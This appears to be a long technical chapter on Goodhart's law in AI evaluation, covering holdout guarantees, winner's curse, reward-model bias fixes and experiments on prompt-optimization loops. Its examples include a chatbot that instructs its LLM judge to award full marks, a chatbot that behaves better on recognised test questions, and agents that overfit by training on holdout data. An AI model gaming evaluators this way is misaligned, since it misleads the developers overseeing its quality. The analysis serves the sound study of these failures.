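More cases reduce 2τ but don't change B(a) − B(c), the difference in bias between the winner and the candidate the developers should have chosen. The two support chatbots in the first section had biases of 0.13 and 0.06, so even with perfect knowledge of M, the developers could have lost up to 0.07 of G by choosing on the judge's marks. They lost only 0.04 because the judge gave the better chatbot a slightly lower mark overall.

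### Extremal failures

Suppose a judge gives an answer of w words a mark of w/1000, up to a maximum of 1, whatever the answer says. Quality also rises as w/1000 for the first 400 words, but then falls at the same rate, reaching zero at 800 words, because readers lose patience. Marks and quality therefore agree exactly on answers of 100 to 400 words.

The developers then search for a higher score. Between 400 and 800 words, every 100 extra words raises M by 0.1 and lowers G by 0.1. The search ends with a chatbot that always writes 1,000 words and has a G of zero. It receives a mark of 1 on every case, so R and M are both 1, and the sampling error is zero even with a single holdout case.

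The holdout theorem applies to the 1,000-word chatbot as fully as to an ordinary one, so the developers know M as well there as anywhere else. But their evidence that M tracks G came from comparing marks with quality in a sample of candidates that gave answers of ordinary length. The search has now moved outside that range, and no theorem about sampling cases can extend the comparison to the new candidates.

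Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to this failure. In the first, someone fits too simple a relationship, which is nearly right in the observed range and wrong beyond it. The length rule fails this way. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it can handle. A holdout would not help in either case, since repeated readings from the same gauge would agree.

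A close fit between the metric and the goal is not enough protection either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with a small example in which a fitted model replaces the judge. A decision-maker chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak at t₀ and then drops to zero at t = 1. The decision-maker fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomly chosen levels.

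With the peak at t₀ = 0.99 and a height of 1, their formulas give a fitted slope of 0.995, and the line explains about 96% of the variation in outcomes. The line keeps rising, so the treatment it predicts to be best is t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 but the true outcome is zero. Only 1% of the data lies in the region where the line is badly wrong, but the optimizer chooses a treatment in that region. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in a problem with one variable. They argue that problems with many variables have far more regions where a model can be wrong without much effect on its average accuracy.

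### Causal failures

People who research an answer carefully tend to cite more sources. Suppose each hour of research adds two citations in a large set of existing answers, and the judge adds 0.1 to the mark for each citation, up to ten. The marks then track research closely. A developer notices this and adds a line to the chatbot's prompt asking for ten citations in every answer. Every mark rises to 1, but the chatbot does no more research than before.

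The new line in the prompt also applies to fresh questions, so their marks will again be 1. The guarantee therefore holds, and M is 1, as reported. But the meaning of the mark has changed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as an intervention on an intermediary. Citations lay on the causal path from research to the mark, and once the developer sets them directly, the mark no longer depends on research.

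If the developer had instead picked the most heavily cited answers from the existing set, those answers would have been well researched. The theorem applies equally to both situations, because in its proof each candidate is only a rule that assigns marks to cases, regardless of how it earned those marks.

The risk of this failure therefore depends on what the search does between scores. Scoring a fixed set of finished models and keeping the best is pure selection, which does not change how the chosen model behaves. Rewriting a prompt after reading its score is an intervention, and an adaptive search may make dozens of them. Even if nobody intends to cheat, an LLM that proposes many small edits and keeps the ones that raise the score will probably keep the request for more citations if it ever tries it.

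Some causal failures also invalidate the guarantee for M. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that anyone using a model of wind speed to place windmills must account for the windmills' effect on the wind. Similarly, once a chatbot handles simple refund questions well, customers may start typing complicated ones into the chat instead of phoning. The holdout score then holds only for the old mix of questions. This failure can occur even when everyone understands the causes correctly, because using the chatbot changes the system.

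### Adversarial failures

The holdout guarantee covers only one of the two kinds of adversary that appear in discussions of Goodhart's law. That adversary is the hostile analyst described in the previous section, who submits queries designed to extract information about the holdout, as in the majority attack. The guarantee holds even if this analyst chose the population of cases.

The second adversary manipulates the evaluator. Suppose a chatbot ends each answer with a sentence that instructs the judge to award full marks, and the judge complies. In the game, this chatbot corresponds to a query that gives every case the value 1. Its population value is 1, and the holdout returns a value very close to 1. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* summarizes its main result as "stable algorithms cannot be wrong without realizing it". That is a fair description of errors about M, but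 an algorithm can satisfy every condition in the paper and still be wrong about G with no sign of it in the scores.

More accurate measurement can even help this second adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant model an agent who chooses which options to offer, knowing that someone else will select among them. The selector's metric equals the selector's goal plus an error X. The agent has a separate aim, A, and offers options for which the product A·X is high.

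In a simple version, let A be an option's value to the agent and X the quality the selector scores. Each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The agent proposes only options where A and X are equal. On average, these options are no better for the agent than a random set, because A is +1 in only half of them. But the selector prefers high scores, so it tends to pick options where X is +1, and in those A is +1 too. Noisy scores would let through some options where X is −1. A large, well-protected holdout removes that noise and makes the agent's plan work more reliably.

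A candidate that behaves well only under test falls between these two adversaries. For example, a chatbot might recognize test questions by their tidy formatting and answer them more carefully. If the holdout cases are random draws from the questions customers ask, this strategy cannot work, because a holdout question looks like any other, and the theorem covers the candidate. If staff wrote the test questions by hand, the strategy may work very well, but the guarantee does not apply because the holdout is not a sample from the population. Developers can guard against such candidates without changing the evaluator by drawing the holdout from real traffic in its original format.

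### Held-out data as a second proxy

In the earlier discussion that Manheim and Garrabrant expand, Garrabrant proposed remedying regressional failures by optimizing one proxy, then estimating the true value with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first's. His example was the common practice of setting aside some data for testing. If this were fully right, an ordinary holdout would protect against every kind of regressional failure.

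The numbers from earlier show how far it is right. Let the first judge's bias have a variance of 0.25, ignore case noise, and let a second judge have a bias of the same size that has a correlation of ρ with the first. If the first judge gives the winner 2.5, the second judge's score averages

2.0 + 0.5ρ.

With independent judges, ρ is 0 and the second score averages 2.0, the correct value for G. With ρ = 0.8 it averages 2.4, so the second judge reveals only a fifth of the overstatement. Using the same judge on new cases corresponds to ρ = 1, and the second score is 2.5. The error from the draw of cases is independent in held-out data, so the remedy works as described for that error, but the evaluator's error is the same on both sides of the split.

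Bastani and colleagues tested a version of this remedy that many researchers rely on. In data-driven decision-making, a planner fits a model to past outcomes, uses it to choose a policy and then estimates how good that policy is. The outcomes of choices nobody made are unknown, so the planner usually estimates them with a model too. To avoid reusing the same errors, a careful planner splits the data, fitting one model on one part to choose the policy and another model on the other to judge it.

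The split works if the second model's errors are random. It fails if both models are wrong in the same way, and Bastani and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. One is a model family that is too simple, as in the straight-line example, where two lines fitted to separate data would be identical. The other is regularization, the usual guard against overfitting, which pulls uncertain estimates toward zero and so pulls both models in the same direction wherever data are sparse. In their second proof, the estimated gain is too large even though the data are split, past treatments were random, the model family includes the truth, and the fitted models are accurate and stable.

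Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real planning problem, the assignment of refugees to cities. Earlier studies had predicted that data-driven assignment would raise refugees' employment by 22% to 75%. The simulation used an artificial population with similar characteristics and 43 locations. A refugee's chance of work depended on the person and on the city but not on the match between them, so all assignments that filled every city produced the same expected employment. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%. A variant that retrained the evaluating model on resampled data also reported large, steady gains.

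The simulation shows that a method could produce such figures when the true gain was zero, but it does not prove that the real programmes have no benefit. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, the team behind one of the earlier studies developed new estimates that don't rely on a model, and Bastani and colleagues describe these as rigorously establishing gains. Evaluating policies with a model is also common. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024, 53 did so. Of those, 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy, and four trained a separate model on held-out data.

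Their preferred alternative uses only real outcomes. If past assignment was random with known probabilities, the planner can look at the refugees whose actual city matches the new policy's choice and weight each outcome by one over the probability of that assignment. This estimate has no model bias, but it is noisy because few refugees match when there are 43 cities. The planner trades evaluator bias for sampling error, which is often worthwhile because the planner can calculate the size of sampling error and reduce it with more data.

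### Unbiased for what the judge would say

Holding out also works on a smaller scale than a test set. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to a question, an evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An OpenAI post reports that this method, with 64 answers per question, beat a version of its WebGPT model trained with reinforcement learning. If the evaluator is an LLM judge whose scores vary from one call to the next, the winning answer's score will on average be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

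Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, give an exact correction for this. When the judge has marked every answer K times, their method chooses the winner using K − 1 of the marks and estimates the winner's value from the remaining mark. It repeats this with each mark left out in turn and averages the results. In one simulation with eight answers and eight marks per answer, the estimate for a selector that uses a single mark had a typical error of 0.14 when the marks were rotated in this way. The typical error was 0.83 when the same marks were used to choose the winner and estimate its value, although the answers' true values ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8.

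Shah and Li prove that the estimate is exactly unbiased for any distribution of the judge's marks, as long as the marks are independent and each answer's distribution stays fixed. They also prove that K marks per answer can give an unbiased estimate only for a selector that uses fewer than K. For a pass-or-fail judge, this is because the average of anything computed from K marks per answer is a polynomial of degree at most K in each answer's pass rate. The true value of a selector that uses J marks is a polynomial of degree J + 1, so the two can match only if J is less than K. Developers who want to evaluate a selector that uses all K marks need only one more mark, for the winner.

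The result is about as clean as a holdout result can be, and it concerns the judge's expected score. Shah and Li note that a judge's mean score can differ from human quality, and no arrangement of the scores can reveal the difference.

Their check of the independence assumption illustrates the boundary between the two errors. They ran simulations in which all eight marks of the same answer shared part of their noise. When the shared noise made up 10% of the variance of the marks, the held-out marks overstated the true means of the chosen answers by 0.055. At 80%, the overstatement was 0.31, on marks with a standard deviation of 0.4. The held-out mark shared noise with the marks used to choose the winner, so it was not an independent check.

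Such a quirk is sampling error if it is limited to one session with the judge. Marks from another session would expose it, which is why Shah and Li suggest using separate sessions and a random order of calls. If the judge would overrate that answer in every session, the quirk is evaluator bias and part of M. The held-out marks then measure M correctly, and more of them would only give the same inflated figure.

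### Verdicts by variant

In the table, "covered" means the guarantee limits the failure's effect on the score to τ, provided the holdout meets the conditions in the previous section.

| Failure | Winner's score on fresh cases, same evaluator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional, error from the drawn cases | Falls back toward G | Covered |
| Regressional, error in the evaluator's response to the candidate | Stays high | Not covered |
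| Extremal, such as the 1,000-word answers | Stays high | Not covered |
| Causal, an edit raises the score without the goal | Stays high | Not covered |
| Causal, deployment changes the cases | Stays high on the old mix, unknown on the new one | Not covered, because the population has changed |
| Adversarial, a hostile analyst queries the holdout | Stays within about τ of the released score | Covered |
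| Adversarial, a candidate recognizes test cases | Falls if the test cases were unlike real ones | Covered only if the holdout is a true random draw |
| Adversarial, a candidate games the evaluator | Stays high | Not covered |

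## What is proved about the distance between a metric and its goal

Most Goodhart failures would remain even if developers had unlimited test cases and knew every candidate's score on the metric M exactly. Proving anything about these failures requires an assumption about how M relates to the goal G, because without one, any values of G are compatible with the same scores. The published results differ mainly in which assumption they make.

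### Heavy-tailed bias

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a metric M as G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. If M is the population score, ξ is the evaluator bias. In the paper's setup, developers draw many candidates at random and keep only the top fraction α by M. The paper studies how strongly M and G correlate among the candidates kept, and how good those candidates are on average. In all but one of its theorems, ξ is independent of G.

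The mildest case is when G and the error are both normally distributed. In the previous section's example of a regressional failure, G had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. If all of that error is evaluator bias, M and G have a correlation of 0.89 across all candidates, 0.53 among the top 1% by M, and 0.35 among the top one in a million. The selected candidates' average G still rises, from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% to 4.4 in the top one in a million. The correlation falls because the selected candidates have similar values of M, so differences in M explain less of the variation in G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly, and call this a very weak Goodhart's law.

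Now suppose that G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the bias follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. The overall correlation between M and G is 0.94, but among the top 10% by M it is exactly zero. Those candidates have an M above 1, so each needed some bias to get there. However much bias a candidate needed to reach the threshold, the excess follows the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 0.1. Among these candidates, M is therefore independent of G. Raising the threshold further leaves their average G at 0.90.

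Selection can do harm when the bias has a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of a bias above x falls only as a power of x, such as 1/x⁴. Extreme values are then much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution, and a candidate that needed a large bias to pass the threshold tends to exceed it by a lot. With a 1/x⁴ tail, the expected excess is one third of the bias needed. Among candidates that score above a threshold m, those with quality g therefore have an average M of

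m + (m − g)/3.

For m = 10, this is 13.3 for the worst candidates (g = 0) and 13.0 for the best (g = 1). M and G are now negatively related among the top scorers, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law.

The survivors' average quality, G, also falls once the threshold is high enough. At a threshold of 2, one of the best candidates is 16 times as likely to pass as one of the worst, because it needs a bias of only 1 instead of 2. At a threshold of 10 it is 1.5 times as likely, and at 100 only 1.04 times, which is hardly better than picking a candidate at random. So as the threshold increases, the average G rises at first and then drops back towards 0.5.

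If G has a power-law tail too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among top candidates approaches 1, because the highest scores come from candidates that really are exceptional. When the bias has a much heavier tail than the goal, the correlation among top candidates eventually turns negative. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the overall correlation is above 0.99999 and the correlation turns negative only among about the top one in four million candidates, so a search that tried a few thousand would not reveal the problem.

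A high correlation among ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to how hard developers can safely optimize. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rules of thumb, a metric whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 remains useful down to about the top one in 50 billion candidates if the bias is normally distributed. If the bias has a heavier tail, keeping fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive.

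The power-law theorems do not apply literally to a judge whose marks lie between 0 and 1, because such a judge cannot have a bias of 10. They fit reward models better, which usually have no fixed maximum. The theorems also cover only a few combinations of distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not derive the answer for a log-normal bias. In their numerical results, which they treat with caution, G rose, fell and rose again.

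El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown. The metric predicts the user's satisfaction but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest metric score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best available setting had a true satisfaction score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that a model this simple is suggestive at most.

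### When the bias depends on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. A judge that rewards a confident tone, for example, may overrate wrong answers more than right ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem assumes that the tail of the bias grows heavier as G gets worse, while its mean stays at zero and its variance stays the same for every value of G. As selection on M tightens, the average G of the selected candidates then falls without limit. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of the bias at each level of quality would find them the same for good and bad candidates.

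Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence. In one, G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The survivors' average G then grows in proportion to the threshold m, with slope

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope is 0.8 when the bias is independent of quality, as before. It falls to 0.73 if c = 0.2, meaning the judge overrates good candidates more than bad ones, and rises to 0.94 if c = −0.2. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that G varies more than the bias, which guarantees a positive slope. G therefore keeps rising even though the correlation among survivors still goes to zero, an outcome they call benign.

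In the other case, G follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the bias has a power-law tail, and bad candidates tend to have larger biases. Among candidates whose bias exceeds x, the average G equals the share of all candidates whose bias exceeds x. So if one candidate in a hundred has a bias above 10, those candidates have an average G of 0.01. As the threshold on M rises, the average G of the candidates above it falls to zero, the lowest value G can take. If G and the bias were independent, that average would fall only to 1, the average over all candidates.

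Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that G falls faster here when the bias has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. If only one candidate in a thousand has a bias above 10, those candidates have an average G of 0.001. But this comparison holds the threshold fixed. If developers instead keep a fixed fraction of candidates, such as the top 1%, those they keep have an average G of about 0.01 whatever the tail. G falls because large biases are linked to low quality, and developers could not discover this link from the tail of the bias alone.

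### Reinforcement learning

Training changes a system step by step, so selecting from a fixed pool is a simplified picture of it. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when that reward is only a proxy for the true reward. Their environments have finitely many states and actions and fully known rules, so there is no sampling error.

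A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In these coordinates, expected reward is a linear function, so every reward corresponds to a direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

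Suppose the true reward points due north and the proxy points 60° east of north. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, where each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. The path then reaches a wall that runs 120° east of north, and following the wall raises the proxy fastest. Each unit now adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. The true reward has risen and then fallen, although the proxy rose throughout and neither reward function changed. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if training always takes the steepest path, the proxy rises more and more slowly along it. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction at each wall, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely late in training.

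Experiments in small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees measured how often the true reward rises and then falls. Each proxy mixed the true reward with an unrelated random one. The pattern appeared in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, so it is not a rare accident of geometry. But its frequency depends on how the rewards and environments were generated, and the figure is probably a poor guide to any practical task.

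The geometry also provides a stopping rule. Suppose developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle ψ to the proxy could then be at an angle as large as ψ + θ to the true reward, so it is certain to help only if ψ + θ is below 90°. Training should therefore stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. In the compass example, θ is 60°, so the threshold is 0.87 of the maximum. The rate is 1 before the wall and 0.5 along it, so training stops at the wall.

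In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. If the developers' θ is too small, the guarantee fails, and the result may be as bad as training with no rule.

### Removing a known bias

If a reward model is biased towards long answers, a developer can estimate how many points extra length earns and subtract them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that scoring a fixed set of answers cannot show whether such a fix worked.

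Developers usually train chatbots from human feedback by taking a starting model and training it to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy under this rule multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Developers test the reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. The standard fix for length bias is to measure how much the score depends on answer length across the audit set and subtract that dependence from the score. Repeating the measurement on the same set then gives zero by construction.

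The fix should be judged by how it changes the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by whether the true reward rises and whether the fix shifts another spurious feature, meaning one that does not itself affect true quality.

| True reward after the fix | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
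| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Their proof uses a small example. Each answer has three features, which could stand for length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds up all three, and the fix removes length from the score. In the audit set the features are independent, each with a normal distribution and a variance of 1. Lamparth and colleagues take four starting models whose answers have the same feature variances but different correlations between features. Removing length changes the trained model's average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. It changes average accuracy by −1/β times the correlation between length and accuracy. The four cases below use β = 1.

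| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the fix, the true reward and the audit answers are the same in all four cases, so any score that developers compute from them, such as ranking accuracy or a win rate, is also the same. Knowing the true reward of every audit answer doesn't help developers tell the cases apart, because the missing information is how the features occur together in the starting model's answers. Holding out part of the audit set doesn't help either, because the held-out part comes from the same distribution.

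The proof depends on the audit answers differing from the starting model's answers. If developers build the audit set from the starting model's output and know β, they can reweight the answers by exp(score/β) to estimate what training would produce. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable when the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, as it may after heavy optimization.

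Scores based only on rankings also don't reflect the scale of the rewards, which fixes often change. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β, so the trained model drifts further from its starting point.

A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome by training one model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then measuring how average true reward and each of the other spurious features differ between the two models' outputs. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes. In practice, developers need a measure of true quality on new outputs and a list of features to track, and they can rule out substitution only among the listed features. The definition of substitution also counts a shift in either direction, so a model that became less overconfident would still count as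 substitution.

Lamparth and colleagues produced a harmful substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a published reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each penalty with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
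| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only those two results would have approved the fix. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in factual accuracy. One likely reason for the rise is that shorter answers leave out hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers as more confident. The experiment does not show that the extra confidence caused the errors, since shorter answers may contain less of what the model knows. It also covers only one small model and one reward model.

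They also retested published fixes on five reward models. One fix, by Huang and colleagues, corrects scores for length after the reward model has been trained. Across all the prompts in a standard set, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias. On a set of school mathematics problems, the correction made one reward model's choices 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

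Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference-based training. None reported enough to show that its fix had succeeded in the strict sense. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though two of those falls appeared only in the retests. Twelve measured the trained model and found an improvement, but did not track the other features. The other thirteen did not measure the trained model's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained model's outputs. Many of these fixes may well have worked, but the published evidence cannot establish it.

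### The assumptions behind each result

| Result | What it tells developers | What they must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout theorems | How far the reported score can be from M | Independent cases, a fixed metric with bounded marks, and feedback only through the mechanism |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Whether stricter selection on M still raises G | The tails of G and of the bias, and in most theorems their independence |
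| Majka and El-Mhamdi | The same, when the bias depends on quality | The joint distribution of G and the bias |
| Karwowski and colleagues | When to stop optimizing a proxy reward | An upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Whether a fix removed a bias, moved it or went too far | The true reward and a list of spurious features, measured on the trained models' outputs |

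Developers can meet the holdout conditions through their own choices, without knowing anything about G. The other rows all require facts about G, and gold labels on ordinary candidates provide only some of them. A thousand such labels would reveal little about a tail that matters at one candidate in a million, and in the audit theorem even perfect labels on the wrong answers don't help.

Labels on the optimized outputs are much more informative. Suppose developers draw 500 fresh customer questions, collect the final chatbot's answers and obtain a pass-or-fail gold label for each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chatbot's G is within about 6 percentage points of the average label with 95% confidence, with no assumption about tails or angles. The interval applies only to that chatbot, so developers who continue the search need new labels for the next one.

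## Experiments on holdout reuse

Each of the following experiments rescores the winner of a search on fresh cases with the same metric. This check measures sampling error (R − M) but not evaluator bias. The overstatement ranges from about 0.1 to more than 25 percentage points.

### Small holdouts

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Litao Hu and Yutong Tang applied the check to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, a model wrote four new versions of its current instruction, answered the same holdout questions under each, and adopted the best version if it beat the current one. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Hu and Tang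 graded every response against an exact correct answer and scored the final instructions on 600 fresh questions.

The hypotheses were fixed before the main study, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. The final holdout score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with a 16-question holdout and by 1 to 5 points with a 256-question holdout, depending on the combination. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the holdout score rose by 12.5 points on average, while accuracy on fresh questions fell by 0.6 points.

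Luck mattered so much because most proposals were bad. The first rewrite of a one-line instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the current instruction. The loop adopts a harmful rewrite only if its score is lucky. If a candidate is truly worse by one standard error and the loop adopts it, its measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

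By the later generations, the search had inflated scores by an average of 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Inflation fell eightfold between 16 and 256 questions, while the standard error of a score falls only fourfold. The winner's-curse formula in the first section would suggest this, because with more questions, selection depends more on real differences between versions, so the factor 1 − h² shrinks along with the noise.

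Published optimizers have the same problem. GEPA evolves a prompt by reflecting on the prompt's failures and returns the version with the best holdout score. Hu and Tang ran it with 16 holdout questions and compared the improvement on those questions with the improvement on their 600 fresh ones.

| Task | Gain on the 16 holdout questions | Gain on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
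| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 holdout questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, but GEPA's final prompts were no better than with 16. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, the gain on fresh questions was 18.5 points with the small holdout and 19.0 with the large one. Scoring a prompt on 16 questions takes few evaluations, so GEPA had collected 91 prompts with the small holdout and only 9 with the large one, and the extra search made up for the noisier choices. Hu and Tang's own loop had a fixed number of generations, so a small holdout gave it no extra search. In that loop, the larger holdout raised the smaller model's true gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It did not help on GSM8K, where no setting gained more than 3.1 points.

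### Large holdouts

Bertran and colleagues studied agents that were scored on much larger holdouts. Anthropic's Claude Opus model worked as a machine-learning researcher on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, photographs and encyclopedia text. The holdouts had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases, except in the text-modelling task, which used 5 million tokens. The agent received a numerical score after each submission and continued for up to several hundred iterations. On all eight datasets, its holdout scores stayed close to its scores on fresh cases throughout.

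Bertran and colleagues suspected that this happens because good strategies are short. To test this, they had a second agent summarize the strategy behind each improvement in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent built a model from only the summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model scored within 5% of the original or better. A fresh agent given a blank message only reached about the level of the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries did carry useful information. For the text-modelling strategy, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8.

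Bertran and colleagues also replaced the numerical scores with the one-bit feedback behind the transcript-counting bound. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, the holdout score and the score on fresh cases differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, which is within the guaranteed intervals. Neither limit would constrain an agent that had seen a public dataset during training. Bertran and colleagues think such exposure is unlikely, since the agents improved gradually, but say that only datasets newer than the model could settle the question.

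One of the eight tasks was to train a reward model on pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. The metric was log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions. A model that gives both answers equal odds has a log-loss of 0.693, and the agent's first attempt scored 0.672 on fresh pairs. A model that had learned nothing would have passed the 5% test at that stage, so the test is weak for this task. The guaranteed intervals do not apply to this task because they require marks with a known range.

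Even a perfect certificate for the log-loss would show only that the reward model predicts people's choices between existing answers. Training a policy on the reward model pushes it toward whatever answers score highest, including kinds that appear nowhere in the pairs. The certificate would not show whether those answers are good, which is the more important question.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of using the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Most textbooks say to choose them on a validation set and keep the test set for the final score. In each run, Fregonara and colleagues trained 30 randomly chosen configurations of a network, picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight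 networks on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The increase was about 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a simplified digit-recognition task, and on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. The splits came from 60,000 images for CIFAR-10 and only about 4,000 examples for each of the other two. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both selection methods picked the same configuration, so there was no increase. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on a separate set of 2,000 similar images, where the two picks did equally well within noise, so the extra accuracy was sampling error.

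Tuning on the test set instead of a validation set hardly changed the rankings of the eight networks. The order was the same under both methods on three benchmarks, and a single pair of neighbours swapped places on the other two. Test-set tuning raised every network's score by a similar amount, which cancels out when researchers compare them. The increase matters if only some networks get it. A VGG network tuned on the test set scored 93.71%, which beats the 93.61% of a ResNet-44 tuned on the validation set, but the ResNet-44 was slightly ahead when both were tuned the same way.

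Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly. Their evidence supports this for a single random search over 30 configurations, and one check with 100 configurations gave similar results. Because random search does not learn from earlier scores, the experiment did not fully test adaptive overfitting. It also did not measure any overfitting that accumulates when many teams reuse one test set for years.

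### Access to the holdout cases

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit. They told the agents that their sole objective was to maximize the holdout score, and let them read the holdout cases and labels. For some datasets they also made memorizing easier. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 holdout from 5,000 images to 200, with a tenth of the labels wrong. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the holdout score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh cases.

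The agents trained on the holdout, either by mixing its cases into the training data or by fine-tuning on them at the end. The guarantee never applied, because it requires that information about the holdout reach the search only through the mechanism. Training on the holdout is also a different problem from the slow leak of information through scores. When Fregonara and colleagues trained networks directly on the test data as a sanity check, every network reached 100% on the two image benchmarks.

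The short summaries were good at detecting overfitting. When a fresh agent received a 128-token description of the strategy and no holdout cases, its model fell clearly short of the original at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and also fell short at 6 of the 64 others. The description is too short to contain memorized answers to thousands of cases, but it can contain a trick that fools the evaluator, such as "cite ten sources in every answer". A fresh agent would use the same trick and reproduce the inflated score, so the test detects sampling error but misses evaluator bias.

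### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy for lucky winners is to require stronger evidence before adopting a change. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with the greedy rule, which adopts any version that scores higher than the current one. The first uses McNemar's test on the questions where the two versions differ, to check whether the new version's wins are unlikely to be due to chance. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the winner on half of the holdout and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third estimates each version's true gain by Bayes' rule, using a prior distribution from a pilot study.

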